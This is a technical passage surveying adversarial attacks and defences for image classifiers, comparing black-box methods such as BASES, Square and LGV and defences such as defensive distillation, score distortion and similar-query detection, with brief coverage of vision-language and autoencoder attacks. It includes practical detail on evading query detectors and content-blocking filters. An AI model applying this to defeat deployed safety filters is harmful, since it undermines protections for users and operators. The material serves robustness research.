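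However, their ranking doesn't separate the effect of a better search method from that of having a substitute model. Square has no substitute, so its lower rank doesn't show that random search uses queries less efficiently. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, MCG and Square both succeeded on 31% of images, although Zheng and colleagues write that attacks with substitutes lead at every budget. At 32/255, every score-based attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. Substitutes therefore improve success rates most between these two budgets, and they also reduce the number of queries.

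Transfer attacks have also improved. SIA, the best of them when any wrong label counts, applies different transformations to different parts of the image before computing the gradient, so the perturbation depends less on the details of one substitute. Combined with an ensemble of five substitutes, it succeeded 78.5% of the time on average across the target models.

That average somewhat overstates how well the attack transfers, because all five substitutes are also among the 17 targets. For those five, the attacker has the target's own gradients. If every attack on them succeeded, the average over the other 12 would be about 70%. Three of those 12 are hardened models, which pull the average down, so the success rate against undefended models that weren't used as substitutes is probably higher than 70%.

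### How BASES works

BASES is a score-based attack that searches over weights for a group of substitutes instead of over pixels. Suppose the attacker owns $N$ classifiers with losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$, each of which grows as that classifier becomes more wrong. BASES gives them weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ and computes

$$\delta(w)=\arg\max_{\|z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L_i(x+z).$$

1. Run PGD on the weighted sum to get a perturbation. This uses only the attacker's own models.
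2. Send the perturbed image to the target, and stop if the label is wrong.
3. Otherwise, adjust the weights according to the target's scores and return to the first step.

If the target behaves like a DenseNet, for example, raising the DenseNet's weight in the group should produce perturbations that work better on the target. With ten substitutes there are only ten weights to adjust, so an attacker can learn from a handful of queries which way to change them.

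Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, used ten substitutes, ten PGD steps and 20 rounds of weight changes. That makes 2,000 gradient computations on the attacker's models for each image, but only about 20 queries to the target by their count. (Their appendix describes BASES as a relative of the Boundary Attack, which is a mistake.)

The small search space limits BASES to perturbations that fool some weighted mixture of the substitutes. If the target shares none of the substitutes' weaknesses, no choice of weights will fool it.

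### Undefended models: a gap of at most ten points

Djilani and colleagues compared 13 black-box attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and counted any wrong label as a success. Nine of the attacks rely only on transfer. Square and SignFlip only query the target, up to 1,000 times per image, and BASES and TREMBA combine queries with substitute models. All the substitutes had standard training.

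The table shows success rates for a selection. AutoAttack, a standard suite of mostly gradient-based attacks, gives the white-box result.

| Attack | What it uses | Undefended ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Substitute | 57.8% | 1.5% |
| DI-FGSM | Substitute | 71.3% | 1.9% |
| LGV | Substitute | 90.1% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Substitutes and queries | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | Substitutes and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% |
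| SignFlip | Queries (labels) | under 40% | 4.3% |
| Square | Queries (scores) | unclear | 16.1% |
| AutoAttack | The target's weights | not reported | 43.8% |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to iterated FGSM steps, and DI-FGSM also resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient. LGV trains the substitute model further at a high learning rate, saves its weights along the way and attacks the saved models in turn.

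The entry for Square is unclear because Djilani and colleagues give two accounts of its 79% success rate. In one place, they report 79.04% before hardening, apparently at 4/255. In another, Square reaches 79% after they quadruple the norm budget and double the number of queries.

Their tables have no white-box result for the undefended model, so LGV's 90.1% success rate can't be compared with one directly. The gap can be at most ten points, though, and the white-box rate is probably close to 100%. Zheng and colleagues report that none of twelve undefended ImageNet models withstood attacks computed on the model itself, although their budget was nearly twice as large.

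An attacker with a good substitute model for the same task loses little by not having the weights of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. LGV, a transfer attack, needs no queries to the target. The earlier Boundary Attack found perturbations nearly as small as Carlini-Wagner's on undefended networks, but it used 1.2 million queries.

### Hardened models: a gap of nearly 28 points

The results are very different on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, where AutoAttack succeeds on 43.8% of images, Square on 16.1% and the transfer attacks on 1% to 3%.

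Djilani and colleagues also report a larger fall for LGV, from 87.39% to 2.17%. This compares an undefended ResNet-50 with a hardened ResNet-18, so it mixes the effect of the defence with that of the architecture. With ResNet-50 on both sides, the fall is from 90.11% to 1.33%. Another of their tables gives 2.92% for what seems to be the same attack on the same hardened model. The difference is larger than the variation they report between runs, but it doesn't change the conclusion.

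They ran the same attacks on more hardened models from RobustBench, the public ranking of defended models. In this table, the attacks that query the target come first after AutoAttack, and LGV represents the pure transfer attacks:

| Hardened model | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
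| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

AutoAttack succeeds about 2.5 to 3.1 times as often as Square and 15 to 30 times as often as LGV. Its lead over Square shrinks from 30 percentage points on ResNet-18 to 17 on Swin-L, because attacks of any kind succeed less often on the stronger models.

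(The AutoAttack rates must leave out images that the model misclassifies without an attack. The hardened ResNet-50 gets only 35% of all images right under AutoAttack, so the rate would otherwise be 65%.)

On undefended models, black-box attacks that use substitute models beat those that don't. But on every hardened model in the table, Square, which uses no substitute, does several times better than TREMBA or BASES, although TREMBA can send about 4,000 queries per image. When Djilani and colleagues gave TREMBA four times as many search steps on the hardened ResNet-50, about 16,000 queries, its success rate rose only to 5.2%. The decoder TREMBA learned from standard models apparently produces few perturbations that work on a hardened one.

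Part of Square's remaining gap may come from its limit of 1,000 queries, a tenth of what other studies allow. *Back in Black* reports that Square has about the same success rate as white-box PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. RIBA also matched PGD in Krone and colleagues' small test on a hardened CIFAR-10 model. Both results are for images much smaller than ImageNet's, so they don't show how much of the gap Square would close here with 10,000 queries.

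### Hardened substitutes

The obvious response for an attacker is to use a hardened substitute, and many can be downloaded from RobustBench. Djilani and colleagues reran the transfer and combined attacks with adversarially trained substitutes. The table compares success rates on an undefended ResNet-50 and on Swin-L, the top model in their copy of the ranking. GHOST, like LGV, makes variants of one substitute, but does so by randomly changing its skip connections.

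| Attack | Undefended target, standard substitutes | Undefended target, hardened substitutes | Swin-L, standard substitutes | Swin-L, hardened substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| GHOST | 49.4% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| LGV | 87.4% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 67.5% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

A substitute works best on a target with the same kind of training. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that a hardened ConvNeXt was a better substitute for a hardened ResNet-50 than an ordinary ResNet-50 was.

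They attribute the weak transfer between ordinary and hardened models to spatial frequency. Ordinary models respond to most frequencies but ignore some, such as the very lowest, and hardened models concentrate on the ones that ordinary models ignore. A perturbation computed on one kind of model therefore mostly changes features that the other kind doesn't use. Djilani and colleagues measured gradient alignment directly on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of hardened targets align better with those of hardened substitutes, even across very different architectures.

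LGV barely benefits from the substitute's robustness because its extra training destroys that robustness. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of LGV's variants to 0%, while GHOST's variants kept an average accuracy of 51.5%.

With hardened substitutes, BASES does better than Square on Swin-L (12.55% against 8.65%) with a small fraction of the queries, and scores about half as high as AutoAttack. Gradients from substitutes can therefore be the best black-box option against hardened models too, if they come from the right model. The conditions favoured BASES, because one of the substitutes was Swin-B, a smaller model of the same family with the same kind of adversarial training as the target. An attacker on a private system would have to guess the defence and find a similar model. On the hardened ResNet-18, which has no such close match among the substitutes, BASES reached 11.95%, well short of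 Square's 20.6%.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

SignFlip's results differ widely between the two benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues report that it succeeds on more than 70% of images against hardened ImageNet models, while Djilani and colleagues report 4.3% against the hardened ResNet-50. The two tests differ in nearly every condition that a fair comparison would hold constant.

**Norm and budget.** Both tests limit the perturbation by its L-infinity norm, but Zheng and colleagues allow 0.03 and Djilani and colleagues allow 4/255, or about 0.016. Doubling the budget matters a lot on hardened models. TREMBA's success rate on the hardened ResNet-50 rises from 3.6% at 4/255 to 9.5% at 8/255 and 32.7% at 16/255. The budget can also change how the attacks rank. Transfer attacks designed to add recognisable features of another class to the image do very well with a large budget but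 fall behind simpler transfer attacks with a small one.

Zheng and colleagues attacked one hardened network with a budget more than seven times the 1/255 perturbations used in its training. Architecture also mattered for undefended networks, as most of their query attacks needed more queries per success on ConvNeXt and ViT than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

Zheng and colleagues' attacks had to produce a chosen label, which is harder than producing any wrong one. This should have lowered their success rate, so the other differences must have raised it by more.

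A label-only attack on a chosen class needs a starting image that the model already assigns to that class. In GuidedRay's tests on ImageNet, RayS never succeeded without one. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report success rates over 70% for RayS too. They state a perturbation limit of 0.03 for this test, but elsewhere they write that such a limit doesn't apply to label-only attacks, which start far from the original image. If they didn't enforce the limit strictly, the 70% figures are too high.

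SignFlip was allowed up to 100,000 queries per image in one test and 1,000 in the other. Even within Djilani and colleagues' tables, the limits range from zero queries for the transfer attacks to about 4,000 for TREMBA. Zheng and colleagues find that successful attacks on hardened models take about as many queries as those on ordinary models, but this comparison excludes images on which the attack ran out of queries.

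Attacks that use substitute models have an advantage that the query count doesn't show. The number of queries per image should include any used to train a substitute, as in the break-even calculation for AdvGAN. TREMBA and BASES need no training queries because their substitutes never learn from the target, but the attacker still needs the data and computing time. TREMBA's generator trains for up to 500 rounds, and Djilani and colleagues' resource table covers only the attack itself. The standard ImageNet substitutes also learned the same task from the same collection of photographs as the target. An attacker on a commercial system may have no comparable substitute, in which case Square or a label-only attack is a more realistic basis for comparison.

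### Does robustness to white-box attacks predict robustness to black-box ones?

Djilani and colleagues propose that robustness to white-box attacks carries over to black-box attacks. One reason to expect this is that if an image has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, no attack can find one, whatever access the attacker has. An exhaustive white-box attack would therefore succeed at least as often as any black-box attack under the same rules. AutoAttack isn't exhaustive, but no black-box attack in their tables has a higher success rate.

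The seven hardened models in the table above rank in the same order by AutoAttack's success rate as by Square's. The last four are too close together for their order to mean much, but both attacks succeed much less often on the newer models than on the ResNets. Among models with ordinary adversarial training, the white-box ranking is therefore a good guide to how well each will hold up against Square.

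How easily a model breaks under full access is a worse guide to how it fares against transfer attacks. ResNet-18 is much easier to break than ResNet-50 with full access, yet MI-FGSM succeeds on 1.3% of images for ResNet-18 and 1.7% for ResNet-50. With standard substitutes, almost no adversarial examples transfer to either model, so the small differences reflect resemblance to the substitute more than robustness.

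The clearest exception is a defence that combines a hardened Swin-L with a standard ConvNeXt. AutoAttack succeeds on 25.5% of images, the lowest rate among the nine hardened models that Djilani and colleagues tested. But BASES with standard substitutes succeeds on 4.8%, the highest rate of the nine and nearly four times its rate on Swin-L alone. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ConvNeXt shares weaknesses with the attacker's standard substitutes. With hardened substitutes, BASES succeeds about as often on the combination (11.8%) as on Swin-L alone (12.6%).

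This changes the ranking more than the level of protection, since 4.8% is still far below what AutoAttack achieves. It would be a more serious failure if a black-box attack did well on a model where the white-box attack did badly. Gradient masking can cause this, because the white-box result is then no longer close to what the best possible attack would achieve.

White-box tests also can't distinguish between most undefended classifiers, because an attacker with the weights can fool nearly any of them. ConvNeXt and ViT take more queries to fool than ResNet-50, which only a black-box test can show. That difference may matter to an operator who can limit how many queries each user sends.

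## Defences that hide gradients and defences that hinder queries

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from ordinary images, and Djilani and colleagues found that this also stops most black-box attacks. Other defences leave the boundary roughly where it was but make adversarial examples harder to find. Some mask the gradient from an attacker who has the weights. Others make the answers to queries less informative or the queries harder to send.

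A developer can mask gradients on purpose, for example by adding a step with no useful derivative to the classifier. Masking can also happen by accident, as in an early study cited by Djilani and colleagues. Adversarial training with small perturbations masked the gradients, and a black-box attack got past the defence by doubling its own perturbation.

### How defensive distillation hides the gradient

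The best-known example is defensive distillation, from 2016. It divides the logits $z_i$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

Brendel and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps.

1. Train a network as usual, but at a high temperature, such as $T=100$.
2. Train a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the first network's probabilities, again at $T=100$.
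3. Use the second network at $T=1$.

Training at a high temperature makes the logits about $T$ times larger. Suppose there are two classes and the network should be 73% sure of the correct one. The logits divided by $T$ must then differ by 1, so at $T=100$ the logits themselves must differ by 100. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax uses the full gap of 100.

Attacks such as FGSM usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. With two classes and a gap of $g$ between the logits, the derivative of this loss with respect to either logit has size

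$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g}} .$$

The derivative is 0.27 for a gap of 1 and about $e^{-100}$, or $4\times10^{-44}$, for a gap of 100. If the network gave its predicted class a probability of 99.9% during training, the gap is about 690 and the derivative about $10^{-300}$.

FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so it should work even with tiny gradients, provided they aren't rounded to zero. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and can't represent anything close to $10^{-300}$. Many derivatives therefore come out as exactly zero, leaving FGSM no sign to use. In early tests, distillation reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%.

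### The Boundary Attack on distilled networks

Distillation hardly matters to a label-only attacker, because the class with the largest logit wins at any temperature. Brendel and colleagues tested this on one distilled network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The scores are again median squared L2 distances per input value:

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
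|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

In plain L2 distance, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were 8% larger on the distilled network for MNIST and 52% larger for CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes "fairly similar", which describes the MNIST result better than the CIFAR-10 one. Still, the typical change to a pixel value on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.6 to 0.9 of one step in an 8-bit image, so the distilled network remained very easy to fool.

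Score-based attacks are a less reliable test for masking. A distilled network may output probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 for every image near the original, so the attacker cannot measure any progress. Brendel and colleagues also point out that many robust training methods create a plateau around each image, which masks both the gradient and numerical estimates of it.

### Getting the gradient back

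FGSM was the only gradient-based attack in that comparison, and an attacker who has the weights has better options. The simplest is to divide the logits by 100 again, as during training, which restores ordinary gradients. Another is to skip the probabilities and follow the gradient of a difference between logits, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. Brendel and colleagues report that attacking the logits brought the success rate back to almost 100%.

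Sometimes the obstacle is a step inside the model and not the loss. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, replace such a step with a differentiable stand-in. Suppose the model first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, a step we can call $g$, and then passes the result to an ordinary network $h$. The rounded value doesn't respond to a small change in the pixel, so the derivative of $g$ is zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient of the whole model. But $g(x)$ is always close to $x$. The attacker can therefore run the real $g$ when computing the model's output and pretend that $g(x)=x$ when computing the gradient:

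$$\nabla_x L\big(h(g(x))\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_u L\big(h(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

For example, a pixel value of 0.34 becomes 0.3. If the gradient of $h$ at 0.3 points towards a brighter pixel, PGD keeps raising the value. $h$ still receives 0.3 until the value passes 0.35, and then it receives 0.4.

The stand-in works like a substitute model for one layer, while the other gradients still come from the target. If a defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially.

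When FGSM or plain PGD fails, the attack may just have been too naive for the model. Masking makes gradients harder to use, but an attacker who knows what is blocking them can usually work around it.

### Why AutoAttack includes the Square Attack

Someone testing a new defence doesn't always know what might be blocking the gradients. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning for each model. It combines four attacks:

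- APGD-CE is a version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-T aims at several wrong classes in turn and uses a ratio of differences between logits as its loss. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick behind defensive distillation has no effect on it.
- FAB-T uses gradients to look for the smallest successful perturbation, much as DeepFool does.
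- Square is the score-based random search.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. The three gradient-based attacks find most of the adversarial examples when the gradients are informative, and Square is included in case they aren't. If Square breaks many images that the other three couldn't, the model is probably masking its gradients. AutoAttack has no label-only attack, though, so a model that masked its gradients and returned misleading scores might still look more robust than it is.

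### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A June 2026 study shows how much the choice of attack matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error instead of showing them the correct labels. For each training image, the network picks a class at random and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Half of the time it picks according to its own predicted probabilities, and the other half it gives every class an equal chance, which makes the training signal noisier.

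These are the accuracies that remained for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| AutoAttack, APGD-CE only | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| AutoAttack, Square column | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Examples transferred from the ordinary network | – | 8.3% |

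Reinforcement learning seems to raise accuracy under L2 PGD attack from 5% to 56%, while lowering ordinary accuracy by about two points. The advantage nearly disappears in every other row.

Zou and colleagues attribute the L2 result to how the gradients behaved during the attack. On the ordinary network, the gradients at consecutive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so PGD kept moving in a similar direction. On the other network, the cosine similarity was sometimes as low as −0.2, and the gradients were about a sixth as long. The attack took 250 steps of length 0.3, which would cover a distance of 75 in a straight line, far more than the budget allows, but only $0.3\sqrt{250}\approx4.7$ in unrelated directions, and less if each step partly undid the one before. Steps that are too long can also make an attack jump back and forth, so a smaller step size might have helped. The accompanying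 theorem doesn't settle whether it would have, because it limits how far a particular run of PGD can get, not what another attack could find.

Their own figures show that the L2 attack missed many adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so any perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 16/255 has an L2 norm of at most $\tfrac{16}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx3.48$. PGD with that L-infinity budget reduced the accuracy of the reinforcement-learning network to 4.2%. Those adversarial examples all fit within an L2 budget of 3.5, yet L2 PGD with that budget left the accuracy at 65.5%. L2 PGD therefore failed on at least 61% of the images even though each of them had an adversarial example within its budget.

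Zou and colleagues ran gradient-free tests, and the results suggested gradient masking. The clearest evidence is the transfer attack, in which perturbations computed on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, far below its accuracy under L2 PGD with its own gradients. Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning alone disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them.

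They also cite the Square results, 12.0% against 11.6%, as evidence that the benefit is limited to gradient-based attacks. But these figures probably show the accuracy left after Square and all the attacks before it, since the columns for APGD-T and FAB-T are identical for every network. If so, Square only lowered the accuracy of the reinforcement-learning network from 13.7% to 12.0%, and the better gradient-based attacks had already found nearly all the adversarial examples, which means the network's gradients were usable.

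The results are better when Zou and colleagues add adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept 32.4% accuracy after the full AutoAttack suite, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. It kept 30.9% against the transferred examples, compared with 9.5%, so masking can't account for the whole gain. On CIFAR-100, the difference after AutoAttack was only about one point (15.1% compared with 14.0%). The baseline adversarial training was also mild, using FGSM examples with a budget of 3/255. Reinforcement learning took about 300 minutes, compared with 20 for ordinary training.

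### Random noise

A service that keeps its weights secret already hides its gradients, and it also controls what attackers can learn from each query. The simplest defence is to add noise to the input or to the scores.

Noise most hinders attacks that compare two nearly identical images. Suppose a probe changes the loss by 0.02, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than three times the change in loss. To reduce this to 0.01, the attacker has to send each image 50 times and average the answers. The attack is still possible, but noise can multiply the number of queries it needs by 50.

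Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compared several defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a ResNet-18 as the target and at most 1,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rates of three score-based attacks. Bandit estimates gradients from small differences in the scores, and BruSLe replaces a few pixels.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandit (L2) | Square (L-infinity) | BruSLe |
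|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.7% | 99.4% | 79.8% |
| Noise on the input | 1% | 11.6% | 80.5% | 82.9% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.6% | 12.5% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Random scaling of the logits | 0% | 4.2% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| AAA | 0.1% | 3.3% | 43.4% | 66.8% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 0.9% | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Input noise nearly stops Bandit but does nothing against BruSLe, whose changes to individual pixels are far larger than the noise. Square also makes large changes, and the noise weakens it less than it weakens Bandit. The limit of 1,000 queries allows little averaging, so the results don't show how many of the failed attacks would have succeeded with more queries.

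On ImageNet, adding noise to the logits lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 1.8 points, while adding it to the input lowered accuracy by only 0.2. Random scaling multiplies all the logits by the same random number between 0.5 and 10, which keeps their order and so does not reduce accuracy. Djilani and colleagues cite two possible improvements from earlier studies: training the network further on noisy images so that it tolerates the noise better, and adding the noise to the network's hidden layers instead of its input.

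The label can also change at random if the noise affects the input or the individual logits. This happens mostly near the decision boundary, where label-only attacks send their queries. Random labels severely weaken the Boundary Attack, but not Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' PopSkipJump. Random scaling never changes the label, so it has no effect on label-only attacks.

Noise does little to stop a transfer attack, because the attack doesn't need to measure anything on the target. In Javeri and colleagues' test, the noise changed each pixel value by about 2.6 steps out of 255, and random changes of that size mostly cancel out inside the network. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients without the noise or average over it.

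Ordinary image processing can also hinder attacks. Services often resize or crop an image before classifying it, which may remove the attacker's small changes. Djilani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such a step made attacks seven times less effective when the attacker didn't know about it. Attacks designed to account for the step overcame it easily.

### Distorted scores and "gradient confusion"

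An attacker can average away random errors, but not an error that is the same every time. AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers") therefore changes the scores in a repeatable way, so that the reported margin between the top two classes follows a wave around the true margin. Over a short distance, the reported margin may rise while the true margin falls, which makes an attack that takes small steps reverse direction. Over longer distances the two margins stay close, so the scores remain useful to ordinary customers.

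Gradient confusion, which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, calculates the misleading direction for each image. Let $\hat y$ be the model's true probabilities and $\tilde y$ the ones it returns. Let $m$ and $\tilde m$ be the margins between the top two classes in each. The defence looks for

$$\min_{\tilde y}\;\big\langle \nabla_x m,\;\nabla_x \tilde m\big\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat y-\tilde y\|_1\le 0.5 ,$$

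and makes sure that the top class stays the same. If the product is negative, an attacker who lowers the reported margin tends to raise the true one. The defender needs the model's own gradients for this calculation, which adds about 15% to the time per query.

The method did best against all three attacks in the table, but the theory explains only part of that. For a very small random move, the chance that the reported and true margins change in opposite directions is $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. This angle averaged 25° to 28° during Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, so the two margins would change in opposite directions about 15% of the time. That seems too rare to explain the fall in Square's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. The average angle was also well below 90°, so the exposed gradient still pointed broadly in a useful direction.

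Javeri and colleagues also claim to prove that the defence slows attacks that estimate gradients. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the size of the gradient that remains after a given number of steps, and the defence raises this limit. This weakens the attacker's guarantee of success, but it doesn't prove that the attack will be slow.

When Square still succeeded against the defence, it needed an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended model. The first stripes and large squares probably fooled the model on many of these images, before the scores could do much to guide the search. Distorting the scores can't prevent these early successes. On the other images, the search may have got stuck because the returned scores jumped irregularly from one image to the next, but Javeri and colleagues don't test this.

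The defence doesn't reduce classification accuracy, but it makes the scores less accurate. On ImageNet, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by an average total of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for AAA. A difference of 0.58 means moving 29 percentage points of probability between classes, for example reporting 51% instead of 80%. This average is above the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after choosing them. An operator whose customers don't need accurate scores could return only the label.

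AAA also did better than gradient confusion in some tests. On the transformer ViT-B/16, Square succeeded on 26.7% of images against AAA and 33.8% against gradient confusion. Javeri and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to get around the defences. One averaged ten answers per image, and the other reversed direction when it stopped making progress. Against gradient confusion, they succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, less often than plain Square. These weren't demanding tests, since the defence always gives the same answer to the same image and averaging therefore can't help.

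A more obvious response is to ignore the scores. Gradient confusion never changes the top label, so a label-only attacker gets the same labels as from an undefended model. Javeri and colleagues concentrate on score-based attacks because they consider them stronger, but the difference is now small. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, AAA reduced the Square attack's success rate to 47.1% with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries. With the same architecture, budget and query limit, Liu and colleagues' DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of images using labels alone.

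Distorted scores don't affect a transfer attack that sends no queries. An attacker who trains a substitute on the target's answers, as AdvGAN does, would learn from wrong probabilities but could train on the labels instead. An attacker who has the target's weights can remove the distortion.

### Detecting similar queries

An operator can also look for the attack itself, because an attacker sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images for one photograph and few ordinary customers do. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, any two images from the same Square attack differ by at most 0.1 in each pixel value. HopSkipJump's probes differ from one another by far less than one step in an 8-bit image.

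A detector stores a short fingerprint of each incoming image, designed so that similar images have similar fingerprints. It compares every new fingerprint with earlier ones and raises an alarm when it finds too many close matches. The operator can then block the account or stop answering.

This works in principle against both score-based and label-only attacks, since both depend on querying small variations of one image. It works less well against attacks that need few queries, such as DPAttack. Attackers may also be able to avoid detection by making their queries less alike or spreading them across accounts.

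The classifier's answers don't change, so its accuracy stays the same. The drawback is false alarms, for example when a customer uploads consecutive frames of a video. A service that receives ten million ordinary images a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 raises 1,000 false alarms a day.

A detector that looks for similar queries can't notice a transfer attack that sends only the finished image. AdvGAN's static distillation may also train a substitute without sending similar queries, but its dynamic distillation repeatedly sends new versions of the same images. An attacker who has the target's weights can run the whole search on their own computer and send no queries until it is finished.

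### When flagged queries cost more

When an attacker queries a filter that blocks forbidden images, some queries are often riskier than others, but a total query count doesn't reflect this difference. An image that the filter flags may count against the attacker's account, while one that passes attracts no attention. If the operator suspends accounts after ten flagged images, the number of flagged queries matters much more than the total.

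This changes which attacks are practical. A score-based attack such as Square starts from the forbidden image and stays on the flagged side of the boundary until it succeeds, so the filter flags every query except the last. A 200-query attack would use up 20 accounts. Label-only attacks usually start from an image that passes. The filter then flags about half of HopSkipJump's probes, and about half of the Boundary Attack's queries when that attack keeps to the pass rates it aims for. An attack that needs more queries in total may therefore use up fewer accounts if fewer of those queries are flagged.

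Like detection, this penalty doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, but it also falls on customers whose harmless images the filter flags by mistake. It does little against transfer attacks, because each attempt risks only one flagged query. An attacker with the filter's weights can check that an image will pass before submitting it.

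## Attacks on image-generating and vision-language models

An attack on a classifier has a clear goal, because the label is either right or wrong. An image editor returns a picture, and a vision-language model takes an image and a question and returns text. Neither output has a label to change, and two correct captions of the same photograph may share few words. The attacker therefore has to define success before choosing a method.

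### Success as similarity

The usual solution is to compare outputs. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for the image $x$, $o_t$ the output the attacker wants, and $S$ a measure of similarity. A targeted attack succeeds if the altered image $x'$ stays within the norm budget and

$$s(x')=S\big(F(x'),\,o_t\big)\ \ge\ \tau .$$

An untargeted attack only has to make the output differ enough from $F(x)$.

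The threshold $\tau$ can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that M-Attack, a transfer attack, reached an average similarity to the target of 0.54 on the vision-language model GPT-4o. For the same model answers, its success rate was 22.4% with a threshold of 0.8 and 6.4% with a threshold of 0.9.

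An attack's success rate also depends on whether it must cause any wrong output or a particular one. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), one transfer attack fooled the captioning model UniDiffuser on 91.1% of images but produced the intended description on only 48.2%.

The similarity measure is usually a neural network too. A text encoder may turn both sentences into vectors and compare them, or a language model may grade the match. If the attacker optimises the same measure that the evaluation uses, the score may rise more than the real resemblance does.

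### Three objectives for attacking an autoencoder

In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) ran some of the earliest attacks on generative models, with full access to the weights. They attacked variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which a decoder $D$ reconstructs the image $x$ from its latent vector $E(x)$, and VAE-GANs, which add a discriminator during training to sharpen the reconstructions.

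In one hypothetical attack, two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent vectors instead of pictures. An attacker gives the sender a slightly altered picture of a kitten. The sender sees a kitten, but the receiver's decoder produces a different image, such as a request for money.

Kos and colleagues tried three objectives:

- **Classifier.** Train a small classifier on the latent vectors, then use an ordinary attack to make it output the target class.
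- **Output.** Make the reconstruction of the altered image match the reconstruction of a target image $x_t$.
- **Latent.** Make the latent vector match that of the target image:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2+\|E(x')-E(x_t)\|_2 .$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack penalises a large perturbation. The latent objective doesn't involve the decoder, because a decoder given nearly the same vector produces nearly the same image.

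The table gives the mean L2 size of the perturbations on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and the time for 1,000 MNIST examples:

| Objective | MNIST | SVHN | Time (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 seconds |
| Output | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 seconds |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 seconds |

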